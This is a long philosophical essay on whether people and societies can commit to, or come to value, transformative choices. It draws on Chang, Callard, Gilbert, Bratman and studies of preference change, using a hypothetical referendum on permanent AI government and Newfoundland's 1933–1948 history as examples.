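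Callard says that the student listens for a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value she does not yet fully grasp. One side of this reason is something she can already feel, which might be the chocolate she will get, a good grade or her teacher's approval. The other side is the value of the music itself, which she knows she understands poorly. Saying that she listens because the music is beautiful would claim too much, since she can't yet hear that it is, and saying that she listens for the chocolate would leave out why she enrolled. As she learns to hear more, she needs the chocolate less.

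So the aspirant starts with a dim grasp of a value and acts by practising, and the value comes from the music. She isn't drifting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, because she knows she is trying to make a big change in herself.

She also differs from someone who makes himself value a thing in which he sees no good. Imagine a man who finds opera ridiculous but whose boss adores it. He wants to love opera because that would help his career, so he plays arias every evening until he does. If a pill could make him love opera by lunchtime, he should take it. The music student should be more careful with pills. One that made her enjoy whatever her teacher played, including the mistakes, would give her the pleasure without the understanding she is after. A charter supporter who sees nothing good in a life run by AI, and merely predicts that she will come to like it, is in the position of the man with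 the arias. (Whether a whole country can aspire is a separate question.)

Some people who change themselves don't need a new value. *Choosing to be changed* describes Julia, an English doctor who is wondering whether to work in a hospital in wartime Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her, but she already values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go. Chang's plastic surgeon also leaves for a war zone but, unlike Julia, seems to need a commitment, because she has been living for her luxuries.

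Callard's account offers a solution to an old puzzle about self-creation. If my new values follow from my old ones, I haven't made myself anything very new. If they don't, I seem to have acquired them by accident. Callard replies by giving authority over values to the later self rather than, as is usual, to the earlier one. The music student looks up to her later self, who understands music better than she does, and tries to become her. Ullmann-Margalit's opter could find no reason to let either her present or her future values decide. For an aspirant, the later values should decide, provided they come from a better understanding.

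The student wants to become a music lover, and she has it on good authority that music is worth loving. Those are ordinary reasons, and they would explain why she enrolled, so a sceptic might say that proleptic reasons are nothing new. Callard needs to show that the ordinary reasons don't explain how the student listens, and here she has a point. Someone who relies only on authority has no idea what to listen for, whereas the student keeps guessing at what she is missing and correcting her guesses.

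It is harder to believe that decisions play no part. The music student can leave the class whenever she likes, but parents and emigrants usually reach a point after which they can't go back. Callard can rightly say that they often start aspiring long before that point and continue long after it. A couple may spend years imagining a child, looking after nieces and rearranging their work, but they still have to decide whether to have one when they only dimly grasp the value of being parents.

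### Choosing an outlook

Tubert (2023), in *Existential choices and practical reasoning*, returns to a view closer to Sartre's. In an existential choice, Tubert argues, a person chooses between whole normative outlooks, and her outlook determines what reasons she has. Kierkegaard's aesthete organises his life around pleasure, so if he is asked to marry out of duty, he will want to know whether marriage is enjoyable. Someone with an ethical outlook will find that question irrelevant. Neither can give the other a reason that doesn't already belong to one outlook, so Tubert concludes that the choice between outlooks is nonrational. Ordinary choices are then rational only relative to an outlook that was not itself chosen rationally.

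The new values therefore come from the outlook, and the person adopts the outlook for no further reason. Chang's account is less radical, because the person choosing keeps all their given reasons.

Some readers of Kierkegaard reply that the aesthete does have a reason to change, because a life of pleasure ends in despair. Tubert can answer that despair is a reason only for someone whose outlook counts it against a life. That is true, but nearly everyone's outlook does, including the aesthete's. If most outlooks overlap this much, a person can often criticise her own from within and move to another in steps, much as Ben-Menahem described. Tubert's account fits best when two outlooks share very little, and it isn't clear how many people ever have to choose between outlooks that different.

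### Whether a person can be wrong

Suppose Sartre's student stays with his mother and comes to believe that personal devotion matters more than any cause. The accounts differ most on whether he could be mistaken.

Sartre allows for only a few kinds of mistake. The student deceives himself if he says that passion left him no choice, or that he had to stay because he owed it to his mother. Taylor would take the second remark as a sign that the student sees his position clearly, but Sartre takes it as an error, because nobody can consistently will a value and hold that it imposes itself on him. In Sartre's view, if the student avoids self-deception, he can't have chosen the wrong morality. Sartre compares two heroines, George Eliot's Maggie Tulliver, who gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else, and Stendhal's La Sanseverina, who would have taken him in her place. He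 thinks their moralities are opposed but equivalent, because both women aim at freedom.

Sartre does add that anyone who sees that values depend on us must will freedom, for other people as well as themselves. This looks like a value that binds the student before he chooses anything. If Sartre can accept one such value, it is hard to see why Taylor can't accept several.

On Nozick's proposal, the student could be wrong to treat something, perhaps revenge, as a reason at all. He could also break his own precedent, but he couldn't get the weights wrong the first time, because there were no correct weights to match. Chang's position is similar. The student could be wrong about his given reasons, but not about which of two options on a par to commit to. For Tubert, he may one day take up a patriot's outlook and condemn what he did, but that outlook has no better rational standing than the one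 he gave up.

Taylor and Callard think Sartre's student could be completely wrong. He might have mistaken his fear of the war for devotion, and described it eloquently. The music student could likewise spend ten years on a composer whose work turns out to be dull. Worse, she could come to love the work and never find out that it is dull. This possibility is uncomfortable, and on Sartre's account his student doesn't face it. But if people couldn't be wrong about a value, they couldn't discover that they were right about it either, and most people who have come to love music feel that they have discovered something.

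The feeling isn't proof, since a recruit to a cult may have it too. The music student could show that she hears more than she used to by pointing to something in a symphony that she once missed, such as a theme that comes back upside down, and getting another beginner to hear it. But she might still love the symphony mainly because she chose it and has spent so many evenings on it.

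## Whether people come to value what they have chosen

The charter's supporters expect to value a life run by AI once they are living it. Psychologists have studied a much smaller version of this change since 1956, when Jack Brehm published an experiment on choice. People rated several items, chose between two that they liked about equally, and then rated them all again. On average, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower the second time.

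The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. If you choose vanilla over strawberry, remembering what you liked about strawberry is slightly uncomfortable, so you come to think less of it. This explanation doesn't involve Chang's will-based reasons. On this account, the change happens to people after they choose, and they may not notice it.

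### The free-choice experiment and its flaw

In a typical version, people rank fifteen items, choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth, and then rank all fifteen again. The spread is the number of places the chosen item rises plus the number of places the rejected item falls. For about fifty years, most psychologists took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

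Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that a positive spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people rank Rocky Road seventh and Chocolate Chip ninth, but 30 of them ranked carelessly and really prefer Chocolate Chip. Everyone then chooses the flavour they really prefer and ranks more carefully the second time. The rankings of 70 people stay the same. For the other 30, Chocolate Chip rises two places and Rocky Road falls two, a spread of four. The average spread across all 100 people is therefore 1.2 places.

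A control group that ranked the items twice without choosing didn't solve the problem. Researchers often excluded anyone who chose the item they had ranked lower, usually about a quarter of the choosers. They couldn't exclude the same sort of people from the control group, because they never learned what its members would have chosen.

To separate the two effects, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and their average spread was 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, and their average spread was still 1.75, which a choice they hadn't yet made can't have caused. So the flaw is real and probably large. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only 40 people in each, the true effect of choosing could have been anywhere from about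 minus one place to nearly two, and Chen and Risen did not claim it was zero.

They also offered a mathematical proof that the flaw would appear under very general conditions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though they proved a version of it. The art print experiment doesn't depend on the theorem.

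Other researchers then redesigned the experiment to avoid the flaw. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants in all, and found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). The statistic d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. At 0.40, a random person who has chosen shows a larger shift than a random person who hasn't about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if choosing had no effect. Enisman and colleagues found no sign that journals' preference for positive results explained the effect. The effect may also last, since PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study that still found it three years later.

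Choosing therefore seems to change what people like, at least a little. It is less clear that committing has anything to do with it. In blind-choice experiments, people believe they are choosing between options they can't see, while the experimenters pick the outcome at random. The Bakadesuyo blog post *Do decisions shape preference?* quotes the summary of one such experiment, in which people's preferences changed after a blind choice but not after a computer openly decided for them. So it mattered that they thought they had chosen. But they can't have committed in Chang's sense to any feature of an option, because they didn't know which option they were choosing.

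Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, distrusted experiments that deceive people and ask how much they like imaginary holidays, so they used lotteries with real money. Each participant first made eight easy choices between a target lottery and an alternative. The target was obviously better for one group, who took it, and obviously worse for the other, who rejected it. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery, neither of which was obviously better. The 298 people who had taken the targets chose them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and the 288 who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times.

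That is as close to zero as a measured effect could be expected to be. But Chang would also predict no effect here, because given reasons settled the easy choices and the will played no part in them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they did not test whether choices involving a trade-off change preferences.

An experiment closer to Chang's theory might ask half the participants to decide what they care about in a picture and choose one on that basis, while the rest choose by tossing a coin. A month later, the researchers could offer to swap each person's picture for a slightly better version of the one they turned down. If committing has an effect that plumping (choosing arbitrarily) doesn't, the first group should refuse the swap more often. That result would show only that committing changes what people do, not that it gives them a reason to do it.

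### Arguing for something you oppose

Dissonance theory also predicts that people who write an argument against their own views will change their attitudes more if they felt free to refuse than if they were simply told to write it. People who felt free to refuse can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. Psychologists test this prediction with induced-compliance experiments, which were among the theory's main supports for decades.

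*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers recruited 4,898 students and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of 3,822. At nearly all the universities, the students who argued against their own views wrote in favour of higher tuition fees. The table gives average scores on scales from 1 to 9, and the last column covers only students who had also given their opinion at least a week earlier.

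| What the students did | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics after the same reminder | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Freedom to refuse made no difference to students' support for the policy afterwards (d = −0.03). Writing in favour of the policy increased support (d = 0.26), although the average student still firmly opposed it. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues modelled theirs on had found a very large effect (d = 2.40), with ten people in each group.

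Critics replied that the students who simply got instructions rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough for dissonance to affect them too. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the replicators answer that nine earlier studies whose authors took the results to support the theory had reported even more felt freedom in that group. Another reanalysis found that among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. But students with strong opinions may both feel less free when arguing against them and be harder to persuade, so this correlation is weak evidence that feeling free caused the change.

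Perhaps the students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Vaidis and colleagues think dissonance may still have played a part, because students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other topics. But among the students who freely chose to argue for it, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to it, which is hard to explain if discomfort changed their minds.

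If the result also holds for the charter, a civil servant whose boss tells her to write leaflets for it will warm to it about as much as a volunteer who writes them gladly. Her change in attitude would then be poor evidence that she had committed to anything.

### Decisions that change a life

Choosing an art print has little effect on most people's lives. When Adrian Camilleri, a marketing academic, asked people to rank life's most important decisions, marrying, having children, taking a degree and taking a job were among the biggest (Camilleri, 2021, *Valuable lessons for making difficult decisions*). Camilleri's later paper, *An investigation of big life decisions* (2023), sorts such decisions into 58 types in nine categories and reports a main study with 658 participants. Many of these decisions would not count as opting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. You can usually leave a job, for instance,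 and you may leave it with the same values you had when you took it.

The psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger's definition is closer to Ullmann-Margalit's. In *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, she describes transformative decisions as ones that can change what it is like to be you and bring you to a point of no return. Her examples include emigrating, becoming a parent, reporting a rape and blowing the whistle on an employer. She expects most people to find the resulting change partly good and partly bad. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes the framework she and her colleagues have proposed for studying such decisions, and their interest in simple rules that might help people make them well. The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how far people come to value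 what they chose.

This is difficult to measure because people who quit their jobs differ from people who stay. Steven Levitt, an American economist, avoided this problem in *Heads or Tails* (2021) by inviting people who couldn't make up their minds to let a coin toss help them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment*, he recorded 22,500 tosses and followed people up after two and six months. They could ignore the result, and many presumably did. But among people with important decisions, those whose toss favoured a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier and more satisfied with their decisions than those whose toss favoured no change.

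If people came to value whatever they ended up doing, those who stayed should have been as happy as those who changed. The difference suggests that change was the better option all along for many of these people, at least for their happiness, and that they hadn't been able to tell. This gives some support to the view that ignorance explains hard choices. It doesn't refute parity, since a person can care about more than how happy she will be in six months, and some of the choices may have been on a par even if the average one wasn't.

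The participants also came through a posting on Levitt's website, according to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016). Someone who uses a coin toss to help decide whether to divorce is probably already close to leaving. The result may not apply to people who were never tempted, who would include many of the 45 per cent who voted against the charter. The participants reported their own happiness, too. A person who has just ended a marriage has more to justify than one who stayed, and so more motive to say that things are going well.

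Chang would say that anyone who simply obeyed the coin had plumped. If so, a person can end up glad of a big change without having committed to it beforehand. But some people may have realised what they wanted when they saw the coin and only then committed to it, and Levitt's figures don't separate them from the rest.

### When a decision takes effect for everyone

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, suspected that people start to view a policy they didn't choose more favorably as soon as it takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) tested this in three field studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

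Laurin surveyed people in San Francisco about the city's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before. Different people answered each time, recruited through Facebook advertisements, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In Ontario, Laurin twice asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in various places, including the parks and restaurant patios where a new law would ban it. Those surveyed again after the law took effect said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. Those surveyed again just before it took effect gave much the same answers as before. The smokers seem to have made the ban more bearable by underestimating how much of their smoking they used to do in the places it covered.

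The third study, which Laurin registered in advance, surveyed the same Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office, and this tended to be true even of people who had wanted another candidate or who thought he performed badly at the inauguration.

These people can't have learned much in three days about what Trump was like in office. Those who had voted for somebody else probably weren't committing to him either. Rationalisation is a better explanation, since people who feel stuck with something find ways to think more highly of it.

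Smokers in Ontario have to live with the law, whereas nobody in the blind-choice experiment had to live with the computer's choice between two imaginary holidays. That difference could explain why people's preferences didn't change when the computer decided for them. The charter would be unusually hard to escape, so many of its opponents might soften their opposition within a week, before the AI systems had passed a budget.

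How far they would soften is hard to predict. Laurin thinks opinion polls generally overestimate how much opposition a new policy will meet. However, *How do I carry all this now?*, a study of Chile's nationwide ban on plastic bags in 2019, describes strong public resentment and extensive media coverage of people who refused to accept the ban, which disrupted routines that shoppers had built around the bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that the effect varies with the issue. Support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

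A law can also change how people react even if they don't come to support it. In *Aspirational Laws in Action*, Depoorter and Tontrup report a randomised field experiment with an unenforced smoking ban. They found that such a ban can make people more sensitive to violations of their new right, whatever they think of the law and whether or not the smoke harms them. This is a small example of the kind of change Ullmann-Margalit had in mind, because people begin to notice and be bothered by something they used to tolerate.

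### Four explanations of later approval

Suppose 80 per cent of citizens approve of the charter ten years after the vote. Some may have committed to it, and some may have learned from experience that they don't miss having elections and that AI systems run hospitals well. Others may have rationalised the choice or resigned themselves to something they can't change. These explanations can all be true of one person, but they lead to different predictions.

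| Explanation | When approval rises | Who comes to approve | What they do if elections become possible again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | When a person puts her will behind the charter, perhaps before it starts | People who committed to it | Keep the charter, unless they withdraw their commitment |
| Learning | Gradually, as people use the new services | Mostly people whom the systems serve well | Keep the charter if it has served them well |
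| Rationalisation | Within days of the start | Opponents as well as supporters | Start to notice the charter's faults again |
| Resignation | When people give up hope of changing it | Mainly former opponents | Vote for elections |

The government could test some of these predictions by starting the charter in January in half the regions, chosen by lot, and in July in the rest. If approval jumped in the first week of January only where the charter had started, learning could hardly be the cause. If approval later rose where the systems did well and fell where they did badly, those changes would probably be due to learning.

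Commitment is harder to tell from rationalisation, since both can make a person loyal. One way to distinguish them is to ask people about things that officials can check, such as how long they waited for a building permit. A rationaliser will tend to remember a shorter wait than the records show, much as the Ontario smokers remembered smoking less on patios. A committed supporter doesn't need to misremember, because she can admit that the system lost her application twice and still support the charter, just as a devoted parent can admit that being with the baby is boring.

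Resignation and rationalisation can both produce what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* illustrates these with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox unconsciously adjusts what he wants to what he can get. Elster contrasts this with planning one's own character, as a Stoic does when she deliberately trains herself to want less.

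Elster's fox rationalises, because he changes his opinion of the grapes. A resigned fox would still think they were probably sweet but stop letting himself want them. Under the charter, a citizen who used to stay up for election results might rationalise by deciding that elections were never any good, or resign herself by still thinking they were wonderful but no longer letting herself want one.

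But she might also be right that elections were a circus. A preference isn't adaptive just because it suits the circumstances, and someone who has lived with elections may know that they were bad. The obvious test is to offer them again. If she welcomes them, her contempt depended on their being unavailable. If she still doesn't want them, she may well have learned something. Older citizens would be better placed to judge than their grandchildren, because they would have lived both with elections and without them.

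The charter's permanence rules out this test. Pollsters could ask people whether they would vote to bring elections back, but people who feel stuck may rationalise or resign themselves when answering that question too. A trial in one city could end with a real ballot, but residents who knew the ballot was coming would have much less reason to do either.

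## Whether a society can commit or opt

The charter vote is a country's decision, but both Chang and Ullmann-Margalit wrote about individuals. On Chang's account, a commitment gives a reason only to the person who makes it. In 1985 Ullmann-Margalit expressly excluded from her discussion decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war or a judge's decision to sentence someone to death. She didn't argue that such decisions can't be cases of opting.

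A citizen voting on the charter is hard to classify. She holds no office, and the result will change her own life, but also millions of others. She also doesn't quite face an opter's choice. In an electorate of eight million, her vote almost certainly won't change the result, so she can't believe that it is up to her whether she lives under the charter. If anyone opts, it is the electorate as a whole. Someone who votes no and loses is more like a person drafted into a war, because the change is imposed on her.

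To commit, a country would need a will of its own to put behind something, and the resulting reason would have to be the country's. To opt, it would need something like a rationality base, and it would have to know that it was about to replace that base. Adding up individuals doesn't obviously supply any of this. Suppose that all 4.4 million supporters privately commit to good administration. On Chang's theory, each of them would then have a reason, but it doesn't follow that the country would have one.

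### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues that separate people become a "we" through joint commitment. In Gilbert (2015), *Joint Commitment*, Bob says to Lily, "Shall we dance?" and Lily says, "Yes! Let's". This commits them as one, because each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know it. They can cancel the commitment only together. Each also gains the standing to demand that the other keep to it. If Bob wanders off in the middle of a waltz, Lily has a standing to call him back that a stranger lacks.

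People can also jointly commit to believe or value something "as a body". Gilbert imagines that Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. Betty must then talk accordingly, at least to Joe, and not look amazed when he says he is about to prove an important theorem. She can do this while privately thinking he is mediocre.

A joint commitment, unlike a commitment in Chang's sense, would still bind the charter's supporters after polling day, since none of them could withdraw alone. But it does less to explain how a country could create a reason for choosing the charter. Gilbert thinks a woman who decides on a whim to have lunch at a café has sufficient reason to go there until she changes her mind. The woman doesn't make it true that decisions have this effect, however, so in Chang's terms her decision only triggers the reason. If joint commitments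 work the same way, they give citizens a reason to stick to the charter but not to choose it.

The 45 per cent are also a problem, because in the basic case everyone has to express readiness, and these voters have just expressed the opposite. But Gilbert allows for other cases. If Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he agrees, his choice commits them both. Perhaps citizens are already jointly committed to abide by referendums, so that a majority can commit everyone. Gilbert does think that political societies rest on joint commitment. According to Lefkowitz's review of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, she holds that to be a member of such a society is to be obliged to support its institutions.

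But Jane was letting Tom choose a destination. If he announces that they are moving to Peru for ever and that he will make all their decisions from now on, she can fairly say she never agreed to that. A citizen who accepts referendums might say the same about a referendum that abolishes them.

De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, objects that Gilbert treats values as just another object of belief. De Vecchi prefers the German philosopher Max Scheler's view that we grasp values by feeling them. The objection matters for the charter because a country could be jointly committed to valuing a life run by AI even if every citizen found that life dreary. People would praise it at school prize-givings and rebuke each other for complaining. Gilbert would have to say that the country valued it, but the supporters were hoping for more than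 outward conformity.

### Shared policies

Bratman, whose self-governing policies offered a way to do without willed reasons, builds shared intentions out of individual plans. In Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, two people share an intention to travel to Boston if:

1. each intends that they travel there together;
2. each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, so neither plans to throw the other into the boot of the car;
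3. each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other on the way;
4. each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal;
5. all of this is more or less out in the open.

They don't need to have promised each other anything or to have the same reasons. One may be going to a wedding and the other to a baseball game.

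Bratman thinks people can also share policies about how much weight to give to various considerations. A hospital board might agree to put waiting times ahead of costs, although the treasurer would privately do the reverse. Citizens could likewise agree on how to weigh good administration against self-rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the charter scores 9 for administration and 3 for self-rule, while the present system scores 5 and 8. If the two count equally, the present system wins by 6.5 to 6. If citizens adopt a shared policy of giving administration a weight of 0.6 and self-rule 0.4, the charter wins by 6.6 to 6.2.

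This is probably the closest social equivalent to the student's commitment to meaning, and it requires no mysterious powers. But the 45 per cent don't share the policy, and Bratman's lecture leaves larger groups aside. The fourth condition also fits the charter badly, because the charter would remain in force even if all its supporters lost interest, whereas the travellers' plan lapses if one of them does.

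Bratman's book *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022) extends the theory to institutions. As Brown (2025) explains in *Bratman on institutional agency*, an institution has accepted procedures for settling questions, and whatever these procedures favour counts as its intention. Some members may be alienated or not know what the intention is. By this test, a country whose accepted procedure is a referendum could intend to live under the charter even if nearly half of its voters hated the idea.

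Bratman also accepts that an institution can intend something without having any reason of its own. In his example, a medical supply company intends to send supplies abroad. Some of its staff want to relieve suffering and others want to keep promises to donors, but the company never adopts either reason as its own. The charter's voters might differ in the same way. Some might want lower taxes, some might dislike politicians intensely, and some might like anything new. Even if each voter had committed wholeheartedly to something, the country would still have done something very like plumping.

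Brown considers this a serious gap, because we praise and blame institutions for their reasons. If two companies adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract customers, only the first deserves praise for helping the environment. We can't tell which is which from their official reasons alone. An oil company might declare that it is reducing its activity in a river delta to protect birds, and actually protect them, but do so only because investors are watching. A statement in a preamble that the nation had committed itself to fair administration would be equally weak evidence that it had.

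### Group agents and the discursive dilemma

Brown concludes that institutions must be agents in a more robust sense. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend one such view in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that a suitably organised group has its own beliefs and goals, acts on them and keeps them reasonably consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a general view of this kind, on which a group that acts together literally intends what it does. Gilbert does not go that far. She speaks of "plural subjects" but, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency*, denies that there is any entity over and above the individuals.

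Pettit's best-known argument for group minds starts from the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting. Suppose three equal blocs of voters agree that the country should adopt the charter only if AI would govern better and losing self-rule would be acceptable.

| | AI would govern better | Losing self-rule is acceptable | Adopt the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
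| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's answers are consistent, but the country's are not, because two thirds of it accept each premise and two thirds reject the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual answers, count all voters equally, settle each question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question, and always produce a complete and consistent result.

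The country therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, but it would then adopt a charter that two thirds of its people oppose. This would make it more like a rational agent, because its decisions would follow from its stated reasons, and it illustrates why List and Pettit think a group can have a mind of its own. If the country voted only on the charter instead, it would reject it but struggle to explain why, since most of its citizens deny that AI would govern worse and most deny that losing self-rule would be unacceptable.

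The vote against the charter seems to reflect the country's will better than the votes on the premises do. The premises are judgements, and a person can accept a judgement without being willing to act on it. A voter in bloc B admits that AI would govern better but still doesn't want to be governed by it. Counting her admission as support for the charter penalises her for being honest. A court may need to vote on premises because it has to base its verdicts on reasons, but a referendum on how to live is not much like a verdict.

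In the original charter vote, 55 per cent said yes. If they all thought the charter needed both premises, at least 55 per cent accepted each premise, and the dilemma can't arise. But it can arise if either of two grounds would be enough. Suppose 28 per cent of voters support the charter only because they think it would be cheaper, and 27 per cent only because they think it would be fairer. The charter passes, although 72 per cent reject the first ground and 73 per cent reject the second. If a commitment means standing behind some feature of an option, it is hard to see which feature this country stands behind.

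### Parity and transformation in groups

A few writers have applied the individual theories directly to groups. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert (Thomas Krendl, not Margaret) and Mintz (2021) note that Chang developed parity for a single agent or authority, and reinterpret it for the many stakeholders in an AI system. They regard hard choices as inherently political because stakeholders have different interests and unequal power. By "commitment" they mean a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how a system is intended to operate, which is closer to a promise than to anything in Chang's work.

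In an earlier version, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) compared Chang's will-based reasons with the new criteria that developers must specify when communities clash. Their example is a dispute over Amazon's facial recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, and 40 per cent of the false matches involved people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low.

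This is a real conflict, but it doesn't look like parity, because neither side thought the options were on a par and each thought the other was wrong. If half of a country thinks the charter is better and half thinks it is worse, the country is divided, but its reasons haven't necessarily run out. A negotiated criterion also isn't a will-based reason in Chang's sense, since it is supposed to bind people who willed something else. Dobbe and colleagues are more helpful when they insist on channels for dissent through which people can object to a system's design and have it changed, and the charter closes the most important of these channels.

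On the side of opting, the political scientist Peter Allen applies Paul's theory to politics in *Transformative Experiences in Political Life* (2017). Someone who stands for office can't know what it is like to vote on matters of life and death, and the experience may change their views about policy. Voters can also face a transformative choice together. Allen credits the philosopher Eric Schliesser with the term "collective transformative experience" and suggests Brexit as an example. Leaving the European Union was a kind of epistemic transformation, because people in Britain had little idea what it would be like until they went through it. It also changed the country's identity in relation to the rest of the world, which Allen calls something akin to a personal transformation.

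The first half of the comparison is convincing. The second is less so, because a country can change its place in the world without changing what its people care about, just as a man who moves from Leeds to Lisbon may keep all his old preferences. To show that Brexit was personally transformative for the country, we would need evidence that it changed what Britons valued, not only what they argued about.

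Unlike a person's values, a country's can also change because its members are replaced. Suppose that 40 per cent of adults value a life run by AI and nobody ever changes their mind. Each year, young adults who all value it replace 2 per cent of the original electorate, drawn proportionally from both camps. After ten years, 52 per cent of adults value it. The majority view has changed, though nobody in the country has had a transformative experience. So a forecast that "the country will come to value the charter" may mean that people will change their minds, or only that new adults who value it will replace some who don't.

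Allen finds it liberating to admit that we can't foresee such things, and quotes Paul's remark that people make these choices to discover who they will become. This is good advice for a nervous candidate, who can resign later, but less attractive advice for a government. Allen points out that politicians also make transformative decisions for their citizens, for example about climate change. Ullmann-Margalit left out decisions of this kind.

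### Newfoundland

No country has voted for permanent government by AI, but Newfoundland did give up self-government. By 1933 the Depression had brought the dominion close to bankruptcy. A British royal commission recommended that Britain take general responsibility for Newfoundland's finances and that an appointed commission replace its elected parliament, and the Newfoundland legislature accepted. According to *Newfoundland's Union with Canada, 1949* (Neary 1983), a governor and six commissioners, three from Britain and three from Newfoundland, took over in February 1934.

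The arrangement was supposed to last until Newfoundland could support itself, and then its people could ask for self-government back. But nobody defined "self-supporting" or set out how the people should ask. During the war, building military bases employed about 20,000 Newfoundlanders, and from 1941 Newfoundland lent money to Britain. It still had no elections except municipal ones in St John's.

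Clement Attlee, the British minister responsible for Newfoundland, visited in 1942 and compared most Newfoundlanders to a man who has sworn off drink after a spell of drunkenness, is tired of abstaining and would like to drink moderately, but doesn't quite trust himself. The comparison is patronising, and Attlee belonged to the government that was ruling them. But rule by others could plausibly change people in this way, by wearing away their confidence that they could govern themselves.

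In 1946 Newfoundlanders elected a convention to advise on their future. It recommended a referendum to choose between the existing commission and "responsible government", the elected self-government Newfoundland used to have. It voted 29 to 16 against recommending a third option, joining Canada. Britain, which had kept the final say, put that option on the ballot anyway. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* gives the results.

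| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Commission of government for five years | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

The June vote offered elections to people who had lived without them, which is the kind of test the charter would rule out. After fourteen years of administration by appointed officials, six in seven voters chose an option that would bring back elected government. This is some evidence against the expectation that people will come to value being administered, but it is weak because the commission had governed through hard times, and a reporter had found it "overwhelmingly unpopular" as early as 1939. An AI administration that ran things well from the start might be more popular.

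The legislature's decision in 1933 looks most like one made under duress. The country was nearly bankrupt and may have had only one viable option, in which case the legislature neither opted nor committed in Chang's sense. On Gilbert's account, the deal could still have created a joint commitment, because she thinks an agreement gives the parties standing to make demands of each other whatever the circumstances. That standing doesn't settle what they ought to do, all things considered.

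The legislators also drifted to some extent, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. They surely knew that suspending self-government was a big step, but they took it as a temporary one. They may not have noticed that leaving out a way back made the decision much bigger.

The vote of July 1948 comes closest to opting. Active History's *Newfoundland's 1948 Referendum* (2018) concludes that voters had ample opportunity to understand their options, and the radio had carried the convention's debates into their homes. Responsible government was a viable alternative, and union would be very hard to undo. Britain and Canada had agreed to work for union, and conspiracy theorists say they fixed the result. Neary argues that influencing a choice isn't the same as making it, and that Britain had plans ready in case union lost. That seems right, but London's power over the ballot still mattered a great deal because,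 as in the discursive dilemma, what the country could will depended partly on who chose the questions.

Some Newfoundlanders also remained attached to the rejected option. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Why did Confederation Win?* reports that some opponents flew their flags at half-mast. From Laurin's studies, we would expect many of them to soften their opposition once union took effect, but in 1983 Neary still wrote of Newfoundlanders who dreamed of a glory that never was.

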